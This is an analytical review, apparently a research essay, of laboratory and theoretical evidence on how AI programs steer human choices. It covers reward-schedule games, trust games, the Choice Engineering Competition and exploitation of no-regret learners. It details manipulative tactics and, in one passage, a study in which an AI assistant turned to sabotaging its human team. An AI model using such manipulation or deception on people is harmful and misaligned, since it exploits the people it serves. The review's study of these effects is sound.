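# Do people become easier to steer as AI systems gain data and better models of behaviour?

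## What steering through learning means and what has to be judged

Steering means shaping what a person experiences or reads so that they choose what somebody else wants. The steerer may be an algorithm, an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Parents, teachers, salesmen and politicians have always tried to steer people, mostly by rules of thumb. A program can instead control what each person sees or earns, record what they do next, and adjust. In simple laboratory games, such programs have moved people's choices towards one of two equally good options. AI systems may get better at steering as they gather more behavioural data and model people more accurately, but that also depends on several other factors, which are easiest to see in the laboratory games.

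### Two buttons and one rule

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) proposed an open competition built on a simple task. A person chooses between two buttons 100 times, and each press pays a small sum or nothing. A program decides which button pays on which trial, following a rule called the reward schedule. Its operator wants the person to press left, but the schedule must put exactly 25 rewards on each button, so neither button is better. A static schedule stays the same whatever the person does, and a dynamic one reacts to their presses. Each schedule is scored by the percentage of presses that go to the button the steerer wants, called its target share here. A target share of 50% means no steering.

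The operator has something to work with because people learn from reward in a fairly regular way. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain a simple account of it with two slot machines. The player carries a running estimate of what each machine pays, its value, and corrects that estimate after every play:

*new value = old value + learning rate × surprise*

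The surprise is the reward just received minus the old value. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one outcome counts. In this example, the learning rate is 0.2, the values start at zero, and a payment counts as 1. If someone presses the left button three times and only the first two presses pay, the button's value changes as follows.

| Press on left | Surprise | New value of left |
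|---|---|---|
| Pays | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Pays | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.36 |
| Pays nothing | 0 − 0.36 = −0.36 | 0.36 − 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.288 |

Another rule turns values into choices. People press the more valuable button more often, and the inverse temperature sets how strictly their choices follow value. When it is zero, they press at random. When it is 5, and the left button is worth 0.288 while the right is still worth zero, the chance that the next press goes left is e^(5 × 0.288) / (e^(5 × 0.288) + 1), or about 81%.

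Suppose the program now puts a reward on the right button. The reward counts toward the right button's 25, but the person has only a 19% chance of finding it. If they press left, the right button's value stays at zero, because the rule changes only the value of the button they pressed. A program can place the right button's rewards when a right press is unlikely, and the left button's rewards when a left press is likely. Both buttons then get the same number of rewards, but the person tends to find more of them on the left.

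Dan and Loewenstein worked out how far the timing of rewards can steer a simulated learner of this general kind. A common-sense schedule, with all the left rewards at the start and all the right rewards at the end, gave a target share of only 55%. The likely reason is that, under the update rule, each unrewarded press on the left button lowers its value, so its early lead disappears long before the end. Of the roughly 6 × 10^46 static schedules that satisfy the constraint, the best one an optimiser found reached 64%. A neural network that placed each reward according to the learner's earlier presses and rewards reached 70%. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan later steered human volunteers about as far.

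Learning only from the options they choose can also trap people when nobody is steering them. After a few bad early payoffs from a risky option, they avoid it and never find out that the payoffs were bad luck. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. In the learning model of *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, the effect is strongest when the learning rate is high or when choices closely follow the options' estimated values.

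How long such an impression lasts seems to depend on whether people stand to gain or lose. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave people two identical bags of coloured balls and rigged the first 16 draws, 12 from one bag and four from the other, to make one bag look better. People then drew freely. They showed no lasting preference when a draw could win something or nothing, but signs of one remained when it could lose something or nothing. Someone who steers with gains therefore probably cannot rely on a good start and has to keep placing rewards, which fits the common-sense schedule's weak result of 55%.

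### Steerability is not predictability

A person's steerability is how far a given steerer can move their choices:

*steerability = target share under the steerer − target share under a neutral schedule*

A neutral schedule might scatter the same 25 rewards per button at random. If someone presses left 50% of the time under that schedule and 70% under the steerer, the steerer has moved them by 20 percentage points. If they already prefer the left button and press it 62% of the time under the neutral schedule, the steerer has moved them by only 8. This baseline matters when interpreting the laboratory results because Dezfouli and colleagues compared their 70% with an even split, not with a group on a neutral schedule. The 70% also depends on the steerer and the rules. Without the equal budgets, the operator could reward every left press and no right press.

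How predictable people are is different from how easily they can be steered. A person who always presses left is perfectly predictable, but no reward schedule will change what they do. Someone can also be steered and remain hard to predict. If a steerer raises a person's chance of pressing left from 50% to a steady 70%, the steerer has gained 20 percentage points, but even a perfect model of that person will get about three presses in ten wrong. More accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence of more power to steer, unless the predictions are about how the person would respond to something the steerer can do.

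Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, give this distinction a formal shape. They split the error of a newly deployed model into two parts:

*error after deployment = error on people as they were + (error on people as they have become − error on people as they were)*

A firm can reduce its prediction error on people as they were by fitting its data better, which is ordinary learning. It can also change people until they fit the model, which is the effect the bracketed term measures. A video service that predicts a click, puts the video at the top of the page and gets the click may have done either, and an outsider cannot tell which from accuracy alone.

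Predicting who is unlikely to act can be a poor way to find who will respond to a reminder. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), Athey, Keleher and Spiess analysed two randomised trials with more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York, some of whom received texts and emails urging them to renew their financial aid by a deadline. The reminders raised the share who filed in time by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 in 2018. They also estimated the effect of reminding only half the students in 2017. Reminding the half whom a model rated least likely to file would have raised filing from 36.5% to about 38.5%, less than reminding a random half. Reminding the half with the largest estimated response to a reminder would have raised it to 41.2%.

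Prediction was still useful there. Reminding the students most likely to file anyway worked well, and prioritising those with middling chances worked best, apparently because a weak reminder mainly helps people who are already close to acting. But the researchers needed the randomised trial to learn which students to prioritise, and could not have learned this from records of who files without a reminder.

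*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) provides a measure of steerability for whole populations. It defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any action open to the firm would cause. Unlike steerability, this counts movement in every direction, not only towards the target. The paper proves that a firm that steers can improve on one that only learns from existing data by at most 4 × L × P, where P is the firm's performative power and L is how sharply its error responds to changes in the data. When P is close to zero, a firm has almost nothing to gain from steering, however good its model.

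### Splitting the claim into parts

When CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, announced the laboratory results, he described the research as theoretical and its implications as "potentially quite staggering". Several steps lie between a hundred button presses and anything staggering, and it helps to write them down as one sum:

*realised steering = learning ceiling − loss from model error − loss from limited control − loss from the person's response*

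The learning ceiling is what a steerer would achieve with a perfect model of how the person learns, full control (within the rules) over what the person experiences, and a person who never reacts to being steered. Removing these advantages one after another lowers steerability, and each drop is one of the losses. The losses add up to the gap between the ceiling and actual steerability because they are defined that way, not because of a law of behaviour. The size of each loss can depend on the order in which the advantages are removed.

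Even the ceiling, the furthest a learner can be steered, is hard to establish. Dan and Loewenstein's best schedule moved their simulated learner by 20 points, but Dezfouli and colleagues later moved a learner with the same settings by 23.4 points, using a program that had to infer the learning rule from data. The best schedule found so far therefore gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. The ceiling also varies from person to person. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues classed 36% of their subjects as resistant.

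More data directly reduces only the loss from model error, which can be large. When Dan and Loewenstein built their dynamic schedule around the wrong model of the learner, the target share fell from 70% to 52%, a loss of 18 of the 20 points. Better data could recover those 18 points, but more data after that would add nothing.

For real people the error is certainly not zero, because the simple update rule leaves out much of how they learn. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options. A flexible neural network predicted 68.3% of the choices of people who were not in its training data, compared with 60.6% for the best model built on the simple rule. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets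 with 594 people and got the best fit from a mixture of short-term memory and a habit that strengthens whatever the person chose, rewarded or not. If that is right, each choice of the target helps the steerer by strengthening the habit of choosing it, even when the choice is unrewarded.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their learner model, the network that predicts a person's next choice from past choices and rewards, on data from people nobody was steering. A steerer then leads people into unusual sequences of rewards. The model had few such sequences in its training data, so it predicts choices less well. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and adding many more records of ordinary behaviour may do little to fix it.

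Limited control also restricts how far a system can steer people. The laboratory program sets every reward in the game, whereas a shop or a video platform controls only part of a person's day. In the market model of Hardt and colleagues, people change their behaviour for a firm only up to the benefit its service offers over their next best option, so good alternatives reduce its power. When two firms sell perfect substitutes, each firm's power can fall to zero. The model assumes that people calculate exactly and switch freely, so it overstates how much competition limits a firm's power. In the same model, a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each user. Data about individuals can therefore make a firm's existing control more effective, so it might aid steering indirectly as well as by reducing model error.

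The last loss comes from the person, who may notice the pattern, try the other button more often, walk away, or let an AI agent choose. More data alone does not reduce this loss. A steerer with more data may spot resistance sooner, but heavier steering may provoke more of it.

### Rewards and messages

The two-button program works through consequences, without telling people anything. They press a button, see what happens, and revise their estimates over dozens of trials. The New York reminders used words to influence a single decision, with texts designed to play on students' dislike of losses and to prompt them to make a plan. Both count as steering, but they rely on different weaknesses and need different resources. Steering by rewards requires repeated control over what follows a person's choices, while steering by messages requires only the person's attention.

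Real systems often mix the two. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a video platform could reward creators for consistent videos, so that audiences become easier to predict, and at the same time recommend videos to viewers.

The distinction matters because the evidence on scale, meaning what happens as AI models grow and train on more data, is mostly about messages. Evidence that a larger language model writes more persuasive text doesn't show that it can time rewards better. The same sum applies to messages, but its terms refer to different things. The ceiling is the most that reading can change a person's mind, and model error is not knowing which argument would persuade which person. Evidence about messages supports conclusions about rewards only if there is a reason to expect the effects of both to grow together.

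Anyone judging whether people are becoming easier to steer then has nine checks to make, in this order:

1. How large is the laboratory effect, measured against a neutral schedule?
2. How much of the remaining gap could a better model of the person close?
3. Do large behavioural datasets improve prediction, and do the gains level off?
4. Does persuasion by messages grow with model size and training?
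5. Does the effect survive higher stakes and real settings?
6. Does it last for weeks or months?
7. Who can be steered, and does personal data help the steerer?
8. How much do people undo by adapting?
9. What changes when an AI agent makes or screens the choices?

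## Measuring steering in the laboratory

In the two-button game, the best steering programs draw about 70% of people's presses to the target. Two research teams reached that figure, one with a trained neural network and the other with a reward pattern designed by hand. The design of the test determines how much of the 20 points above an even split counts as steering.

### What makes a test sound

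Both buttons must carry the same number of rewards, or the game would show only that people choose the button that pays more. Dezfouli and colleagues used software to enforce this. Once the steerer has placed 25 rewards on a button, that button pays nothing more. If the steerer has held back too many, the software places the missing rewards on the last trials, whether or not this helps the steerer. Someone who presses at random will therefore collect about the same amount from each button.

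A test also needs a neutral baseline. The two-button studies lack one and use an even split instead, which Dezfouli and colleagues admit is somewhat naive. Researchers can partly make up for this by randomly assigning people to different steerers. Any habit of pressing left then affects every group about equally, so researchers can trust the difference between two steerers even if they can't trust how far each one is from 50%.

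Researchers should test a steering program on people who were not in its training data. A flexible model can learn the quirks of the people it was trained on, and a program that exploits those quirks will look more effective than it is if it is tested on the same people.

The researchers should also fix their measure before they see any results. If they chose it afterwards, they might report only the last 20 presses, or only the people who responded, and find an effect in almost any data. Dan and Loewenstein announced their measure, the average target share over all sessions played under a schedule, before anyone entered their competition. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same measure and kept every participant in the two-button game.

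### A neural network trained to steer

Dezfouli and colleagues started with records of 484 people who had played the two-button game while nobody was trying to steer them. They fitted a learner model to these records, in the form of a recurrent neural network. Such a network keeps a short list of numbers, its internal state, and updates the list after every press and outcome. The list works as a summary of what the person has done and won so far. From this summary, the network computes the chance that the next press goes left or right. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible:

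*loss = −(sum, over all people and presses, of log(chance the model gave to the button the person pressed))*

A press adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a 90% chance and about 2.3 if the model gave it a 10% chance, so confident mistakes add the most. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit the errors from covariate shift. They tried internal states of between 3 and 10 numbers and chose 10 for this game.

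They then stopped training the learner model and used it in place of people to train the steerer. This training used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total. The steerer scored whenever the learner model chose the target button. Before each trial, it received the learner model's internal state and predictions, the trial number, and the number of rewards already placed on each button. It then placed a reward on both buttons, on one, or on neither. Because its score was added up over all 100 trials, the steerer could learn to place rewards in ways that lowered the chance of a target choice on one trial but raised it on later ones.

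Training on real people would have taken far too long. The researchers tried 18 combinations of training settings, ran each for up to 900,000 steps, and checked progress with 2,000 simulated games at a time. They kept the version with the highest average target share.

The researchers then tested the steerer on 157 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. During these games, the learner model made no choices of its own. It updated its summary of each person's presses, and the steerer used that summary to place the next rewards. On average, 70% of presses went to the target, somewhat fewer than in the simulations.

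The researchers worked out the steerer's tactics from simulated games. In one game, it began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target button. Once the simulated player had settled there, it rewarded that button only occasionally, which saved rewards for later without losing many presses. It used up the other button's rewards while the player was unlikely to press it. When the player did switch to the other button, the steerer briefly added more rewards to the target. In another game, the player tended to return to the target after one unrewarded press of the other button. The steerer placed a reward on the other button straight after each such press, when the player was about to switch back. Nobody had programmed these tactics or given the steerer any information about the psychology of learning.

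### Inducing errors and building trust

Dezfouli and colleagues applied the same method to two other tasks. The first tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. Participants see 350 signals and have to press the space bar for a common one, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle, which appears 10% of the time. The steerer controls only when the rare signals appear, not any rewards, and it tries to cause as many mistakes as possible. It receives no information about the person playing, so it can exploit only what people have in common.

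The learner model for this task was trained on data from 770 people who saw the rare signals at random moments. The trained steerer was then tested on 139 new people, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the signals came at random. That is almost a quarter more errors, but the error rate rose only from 2.7% to 3.3% of all signals. The steerer put more of the rare signals late in the session, when people make more errors. It could not put them all at the end, probably because a burst of rare signals would have made people alert again.

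Unlike the two-button game, this test has a neutral comparison. However, the researchers recruited the steered group after collecting the neutral data, so people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The researchers also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. If the steerer pushed some people to that limit, the published difference understates its effect.

The last task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor receives 20 units of play money and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee, played here by the steerer, returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. The researchers first had 232 people play against a trustee that repaid at random, and found that people generally invested more after a generous repayment. They used these data to train one steerer to earn as much as possible for itself and another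 to make both sides' final earnings equal. The first played against 209 new people and the second against 155.

The profit-seeking steerer earned significantly more than the random trustee. It usually began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little in an early round, it returned up to 75% to encourage them.

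The profit-seeking steerer's profit is a poor measure of steering because a trustee can also earn more by keeping more. Suppose an investor sends 10 units every round, which are tripled to 30, whatever the trustee does. A trustee that returns half keeps 15 units per round, and one that returns nothing keeps 30, though neither has changed the investor's behaviour. The random trustee returned half on average, so some of the profit-seeking steerer's advantage must come from returning less. Its generous early repayments are better evidence of steering, since they increase its profit only if they raise later investments. To measure the effect properly, the researchers could have added a trustee that made the same repayments in a shuffled order.

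The fairness-seeking steerer used the same method and also had to influence people to reach its goal. If an investor sends 10 of the 20 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both sides with 20. If the investor sends only 4, they still hold 16 while the trustee has at most 12, so no repayment can make the round equal. The steerer therefore repaid generously in the early rounds to raise investments, and later repaid in proportion to them. The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with either the random or the profit-seeking trustee. Nobody asked the investors whether they approved of this goal, though many might have.

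### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein's competition used the two-button game to test whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb do. They called designers who optimise a schedule with a model of choice "choice engineers", and those who work from qualitative principles "choice architects". Both groups could enter and use data from 400 people who had already played under various static schedules. The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, each of whom made 100 choices under a single schedule.

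The published results look contradictory. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), reported that choice engineering was the most successful approach. In *Beyond intuition* (2025), its announcement of that paper, Hebrew University said the winning schedule was designed with a psychological model called CATIE and significantly outperformed schedules that relied on intuition or on Q-learning, the simple update rule in the slot machine example. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) reported in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their own entry, which used no mathematical model of choice, beat every other schedule with a target share of 69.8%.

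Both reports can be right because the rules of the Choice Engineering Competition provided for two winners, one among static schedules, which stay the same whatever people do, and one among dynamic schedules, which react to what people do. In each track, the schedule with the highest average target share won. The organisers' paper seems to cover only the static track, since Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier preprint about the competition that way. CATIE therefore won the static track, and the organisers' claim about the most successful approach does not extend to the dynamic track. The hand-designed program won the dynamic track and also scored higher than every static schedule.

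The organisers chose the winners by a method called successive rejects. They tried every schedule on some people, dropped the weakest, and gave the remaining schedules more participants, which helps separate close competitors and makes the leaders' scores more precise. Test statistics published by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues imply that about 600 people played under the leading static schedule and 131 under each of the two versions of their own program. With 600 people, luck can have added little to the static winner's score.

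### Why CATIE beat simpler models

CATIE stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration, the four tendencies it combines. In this model, people recall what an option paid in similar earlier situations, follow recent trends, repeat their last choice, and sometimes try something else. The model grew out of evidence that people look for patterns even where there are none.

*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) reports that after a risky option pays off with a rare win, people are at first fairly likely to choose it again. Their willingness drops to its lowest point on the second trial after the win, climbs for about 15 trials, and then falls again. The simple update rule can't produce this dip and long climb, because under it a win makes people more likely to choose the option again and the effect then fades. People who expect wins to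 come at intervals might well behave like this. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* notes that CATIE explains these findings by adding tendencies such as inertia, and that it requires less memory than an earlier pattern-based account.

In Dan and Loewenstein's 2019 simulations, a schedule designed for CATIE barely influenced a simulated Q-learner, for which CATIE was the wrong model. With real people, the CATIE schedule instead outperformed those designed for Q-learning. A steerer can thus gain from a model that describes people better, but how much is harder to say. In Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' paper, the leading static schedule reached roughly 65%, and the best static schedule that the same team had designed by intuition reached about 64%.

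*Behind RaCaS*, an account by a team member, explains how the team designed that static schedule. They put the target's rewards early to create a good first impression, and delayed many of the other button's rewards until the end. They hid others right after a target reward, reasoning that people rarely switch just after winning. The account reports no significant difference between this schedule and the static winner. This seems to conflict with the university's statement that CATIE significantly outperformed intuition, unless the statement refers to the intuition-based entries as a group. In either case, the best formal model had at most a small lead over the best rule of thumb.

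### A pattern as carrot and stick

The idea for the winning dynamic program came by chance, when the team tried out its static schedules on colleagues who kept saying they had worked out the logic of the game. The designers concluded that the feeling of understanding a pattern might attract people as much as the rewards did. They built RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick, around that idea.

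RaCaS rewards presses on the target button in a pattern that people can discover. At first, it rewards every second press. The interval then grows in steps until only every fifth press is rewarded, and shrinks again towards the end of the game. If someone tries the other button, the pattern stops and resumes only once they have committed to the target again. The other button's rewards mostly fall on trials when the target is also rewarded, so a person following the pattern has little reason to switch. Any remaining rewards for the other button come in the last trials.

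The two versions of the program reached 70.4% and 69.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Each version in effect repeated the other's result on different people. The first beat the leading static schedule by about 3 to 8 points, and the second beat it by about 2 to 7. Since the organisers assigned people to schedules at random, these margins don't depend on what result a neutral schedule would have produced.

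Shani-Narkiss and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake, but the experiment can't distinguish this from ordinary learning. People under RaCaS found about three quarters of their rewards on the target side, although the program had placed equal numbers on both. As they pressed the other button less, the program could hide more of that button's rewards, so they often found nothing when they did try it. In their experience, the target was the better button. Someone who followed only the update rule and had no preference for regularity might have moved in the same direction.

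A cleaner test would compare RaCaS with a version that rewards the target equally often and hides the other button's rewards equally well, but makes the pattern of rewards irregular. Any drop in the target's share of choices would show how much regularity adds. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manipulate the possible causes separately, and that a sense of control or a dislike of uncertainty could also explain the effect.

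They also suggest that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete. CATIE's success suggests the same, but also that the missing part can be formally modelled. CATIE already includes a search for patterns, so it might predict some of RaCaS's effect.

### Two methods, one result

| Steerer | What its designers worked from | Reacts to the person | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network of Dezfouli and colleagues | Learner model fitted to 484 people | Yes | 70% |
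| RaCaS | An idea about patterns, tried out on colleagues | Yes | 69.8% |
| Leading static schedule (CATIE) | Psychological model of choice | No | about 65% |
| RaCaS team's best static schedule | Rules of thumb | No | about 64% |

The neural network and RaCaS played the same game under the same limits, with people from the same marketplace who earned the same small payments. The comparison is still loose, because the two teams tested different people at different times, and Dezfouli and colleagues had changed the software and the instructions. The difference between the results is also subject to chance. Individual target shares under RaCaS typically lay about 17 points from the average. If people varied as much under the neural network, then with samples of 157 and 262 the true difference could be about three points above or below the measured one. The figures therefore rule out a large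 advantage for the neural network in this game, but not a small one.

Reacting to each person's behaviour seems to have mattered more than whether a schedule was based on a model or a hunch. The RaCaS team's dynamic program scored about 6 points higher than their best static schedule. Dan and Loewenstein's simulations had shown a gap of the same size between the best static schedule and the dynamic one. Part of the team's gain may come from the rhythm, which they also changed. But a dynamic program can use what a particular person has just done, and old records don't contain that information.

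Two very different methods may both have reached 70% because that is the most anyone can achieve in this game, given the equal budgets and people's habit of trying both buttons. The agreement could equally be a coincidence. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues chose many details of RaCaS arbitrarily and regard its score as a lower bound, and Dezfouli and colleagues used a very small network. Nobody has shown that a larger model with more data would also stop at 70%.

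The heavier modelling clearly made the method more general. Dezfouli and colleagues used essentially one procedure to place rewards, time signals and repay investors, with no theory of why people err or trust. The RaCaS team needed an insight into this particular game, several rounds of testing on colleagues, and a lot of code for special cases. Their idea about rhythm would not tell anyone how to repay investors. If this holds more widely, better models may first make steering easier to set up in new situations, and only later, if at all, make it stronger in any one of them.

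Some evidence suggests that modelling matters more in richer tasks. *Learning to Lie* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant to a human team behaved normally for 10 rounds and then tried to harm the team's decisions for 15. With 12 teams, the assistant chose its attacks using a hand-built model of human thinking, and with 13 it used a model learned from data. Scores in both groups fell below the level projected from the first 10 rounds, but the fall was statistically significant only with the learned model, which also did significantly more damage than the hand-built one. The experiment was small. It also had no group whose assistant stayed honest throughout, so tiredness or harder late rounds may account for some of the fall. But these would have affected both groups, so they can't easily explain why the learned model did more harm.

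## Working out how much a better model of the person can add

Every steering program relies on a model of the person, and in simulations a program with the wrong model loses most of its effect. The gain from improving a model that is already fairly good is harder to work out. It depends on how small prediction errors build up over many choices, and on how far anyone could steer the person, given how that person learns.

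### Steering with the wrong model

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two steerers for the two-button game in the same way, one on records of people and the other on records of 1,000 simulated Q-learners, which follow the simple update rule. The team then tried each steerer on both people and Q-learners.

| Steerer trained on | Played against | Target share |
|---|---|---|
| People | Learner model fitted to people | 76.4% |
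| Q-learners | Learner model fitted to people | 58.1% |
| Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| People | Q-learners | 55.2% |

Against either opponent, the steerer with the wrong training did about 18 points worse. Its effect was only 5 to 8 points above an even split, instead of 23 to 26. The dynamic schedule that Dan and Loewenstein built around the wrong model also lost 18 points.

Using the wrong model can be worse than using no model. Against a simulated Q-learner, Dan and Loewenstein's static schedule for CATIE reached 53%, compared with 55% for the common-sense schedule.

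These tests compare very different models, so they provide little evidence about the gain from making a good model slightly better. They also didn't have any real people play against a mismatched steerer. The closest evidence from people comes from the Choice Engineering Competition, where the CATIE schedule beat the schedules designed for Q-learning but led the best rule of thumb by only about a point.

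### From simulated people to real ones

The steerer trained on human records drew 76.4% of presses to the target in simulation and 70% with 157 real people, so about a quarter of the simulated effect disappeared. If people varied as much as they did under RaCaS, chance would move the 70% figure by about 3 points either way, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Dezfouli and colleagues used records from Dan and Loewenstein's earlier work, and suggest that the people in those records may have differed from the volunteers they tested. The volunteers also read different instructions.

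They also discuss covariate shift, where a model is used on data unlike its training data. For example, one of their simulated games opened with an unbroken run of rewards, which was probably rare in the training data. If a schedule scatters 25 rewards at random over 100 trials, a button starts with five rewards in a row in only about 7 games out of 10,000. A model trained on such games would have to extrapolate to predict how people respond to the run. Training the steerer can make this worse, because it favours the sequences that work best on the model, including those where the model overestimates how easily people give in.

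The steerer for the Q-learners reached 73.8% against the network fitted to them and 73.4% against the Q-learners themselves, so it did almost as well against the real targets as against the model. It too probably led its targets into unusual sequences, which suggests that covariate shift need not reduce performance much when the model has captured the learning rule. But the Q-learners all followed one rule with the same settings, unlike people. In the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, the best training length was 46,700 steps for the Q-learner network and only 1,100 for the human one. The human records apparently contained less regularity for a network to find, or too few examples of it.

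A further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would recruit new volunteers from one pool, steer half of them, and check the model's predictions for both halves. If the volunteers differ from the people in the old records, the predictions should be poor for both halves. If covariate shift is the cause, they should be poor mainly for the people being steered.

The gap of 6.4 points measures how over-optimistic the simulation was, not how much a better model would gain. A more accurate model might help the steerer find better tactics and move real people further, or it might only lower the simulated figure to 70%.

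### How small errors build up

A simple calculation shows how much a model's errors could matter. A person's history is the list of their presses and outcomes so far. Suppose that, for every possible history, the model's estimate of the chance of a target press is wrong by at most *e*.

Now imagine a real person and a simulated one playing against the same steerer. As long as their histories match, the steerer treats them alike, and their chances of pressing the target differ by at most *e*. Their presses can then be paired so that the two players part ways on any given trial with a probability of at most *e*. By trial *t*, the chance that they have parted is at most *t* × *e*, so their chances of a target press on that trial can't differ by more than this. The average over all *T* trials gives the bound:

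*difference between predicted and real target share ≤ (e + 2e + … + Te) / T = e(T + 1) / 2*

If *e* is 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point, the difference is at most about 5 points over 100 choices and 50 points over 1,000. Over 1,000 choices, a predicted target share of 70% could therefore turn out to be 20%, so the prediction gives no useful guarantee. A slightly tighter calculation, which allows for the fact that the two histories can diverge only once, lowers the 50-point limit to 37 points, still more than the whole laboratory effect.

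The same reasoning gives a limit on how much a better model can add. Suppose a steerer has found the best plan according to its model. The model may overestimate how well that plan works on real people, and it may underestimate the plan that would work best on them. Each error is at most e(T + 1)/2, so a perfect model could add at most e(T + 1), or about 10 points over 100 choices when *e* is 0.001.

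Real models make much larger errors. With an *e* of 0.05, the first limit reaches 50 points after 19 choices. But the calculation assumes the worst case, in which a single unexpected press can decide everything that follows. In practice, a steerer that watches the person can respond to an unexpected press and steer them back, as the trained network did when it briefly added rewards to the target.

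Suppose one unexpected press changes the expected number of target presses, from that trial to the end, by at most *k*. Each trial then adds at most *e* × *k* presses to the difference, so the target share is off by at most *e* × *k* however long the game lasts. If *e* is 0.001 and *k* is 10, the share is off by at most 1 percentage point, whether the game has 100 choices or 1,000.

A steerer can also reduce the errors themselves. For designing experiments, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing a program on people, retraining the learner model on the new records, and repeating both steps until people behave as intended. This would supply data from the situations that steering creates. Dezfouli and colleagues expect the procedure to converge often but have not shown that it does.

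### What the person's way of learning allows

Even with a perfect model of a person, an AI system can steer them only as far as their way of learning allows. Game theorists study this limit by asking how much a player can earn when they know their opponent's learning rule. They usually assume that the opponent is a no-regret learner, which in the long run does about as well as if it had made the best single choice every time. Its regret is how much more it would have earned by doing that.

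They compare the steerer's earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is what the steerer would earn by openly committing to a strategy, perhaps a random mix of moves, if the other player then chose the best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved under mild assumptions that a steerer can earn almost this much per round against any no-regret learner, without knowing its algorithm. In some games, a steerer can earn more. In the example below, adapted from theirs, the steerer picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell lists the steerer's payoff, then the learner's.

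| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steerer wants the learner to play Right while the steerer plays Bottom. But if the steerer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner does best with Middle, and the steerer loses 2 per round. If the steerer commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

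Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the column that would have earned it the most so far. The steerer plays Top for 500 rounds. Left is soon ahead, so the learner plays it, and by round 500 the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. The steerer has earned almost nothing. It then switches to Bottom, which lowers Left's total by 1 per round. After 50 rounds, Left has dropped to 0 and the learner moves to Right. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but its total started at −500, so it catches up only at the end. The steerer earns 2 per round for about 450 rounds, or about 900 in all.

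The learner finishes with a total payoff of about 0, and no single column would have earned it more over the whole game. So it has no regret, even though the steerer directed its choices for 1,000 rounds.

Swap regret, a stricter test, is the amount a learner would have gained by replacing one of its choices with another every time it made that choice. This learner would have earned about 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner keeps such missed gains negligible in the long run, so it would have moved to Middle and ended the steerer's profit.

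Deng and colleagues proved that no steerer can average more than the Stackelberg value per round, in the long run, against a no-swap-regret learner. They grouped the rounds by what the learner played. Within each group, the learner's choice was close to the best reply to the steerer's average behaviour, so the steerer could average at most the Stackelberg value.

A better model of how such a learner updates therefore doesn't help the steerer. The steerer needs to know what the learner wants, but can then get nearly the maximum payoff by committing to a fixed strategy. Detailed behavioural data may not help much against many exploitable learners either. Deng and colleagues call a learner mean-based if it rarely picks an option whose total payoff so far is well behind the best. To predict such a learner, the steerer only has to keep track of those totals.

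When the learner has only two options, every no-regret learner is also a no-swap-regret learner, so this kind of exploitation requires at least three. The theory therefore rules out steering that leaves people worse off in the two-button game, but it doesn't limit steering between equally good options, and both buttons there hold 25 rewards. Someone who presses left every time collects as much as someone who presses right every time, and has no regret of either kind, so the theory sets no limit below 100% on the target share.

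### Free goods first, high prices later

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) works through a more familiar case, in which a seller offers the same buyer one item per round. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the other quarter. Over 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price brings in about $300.

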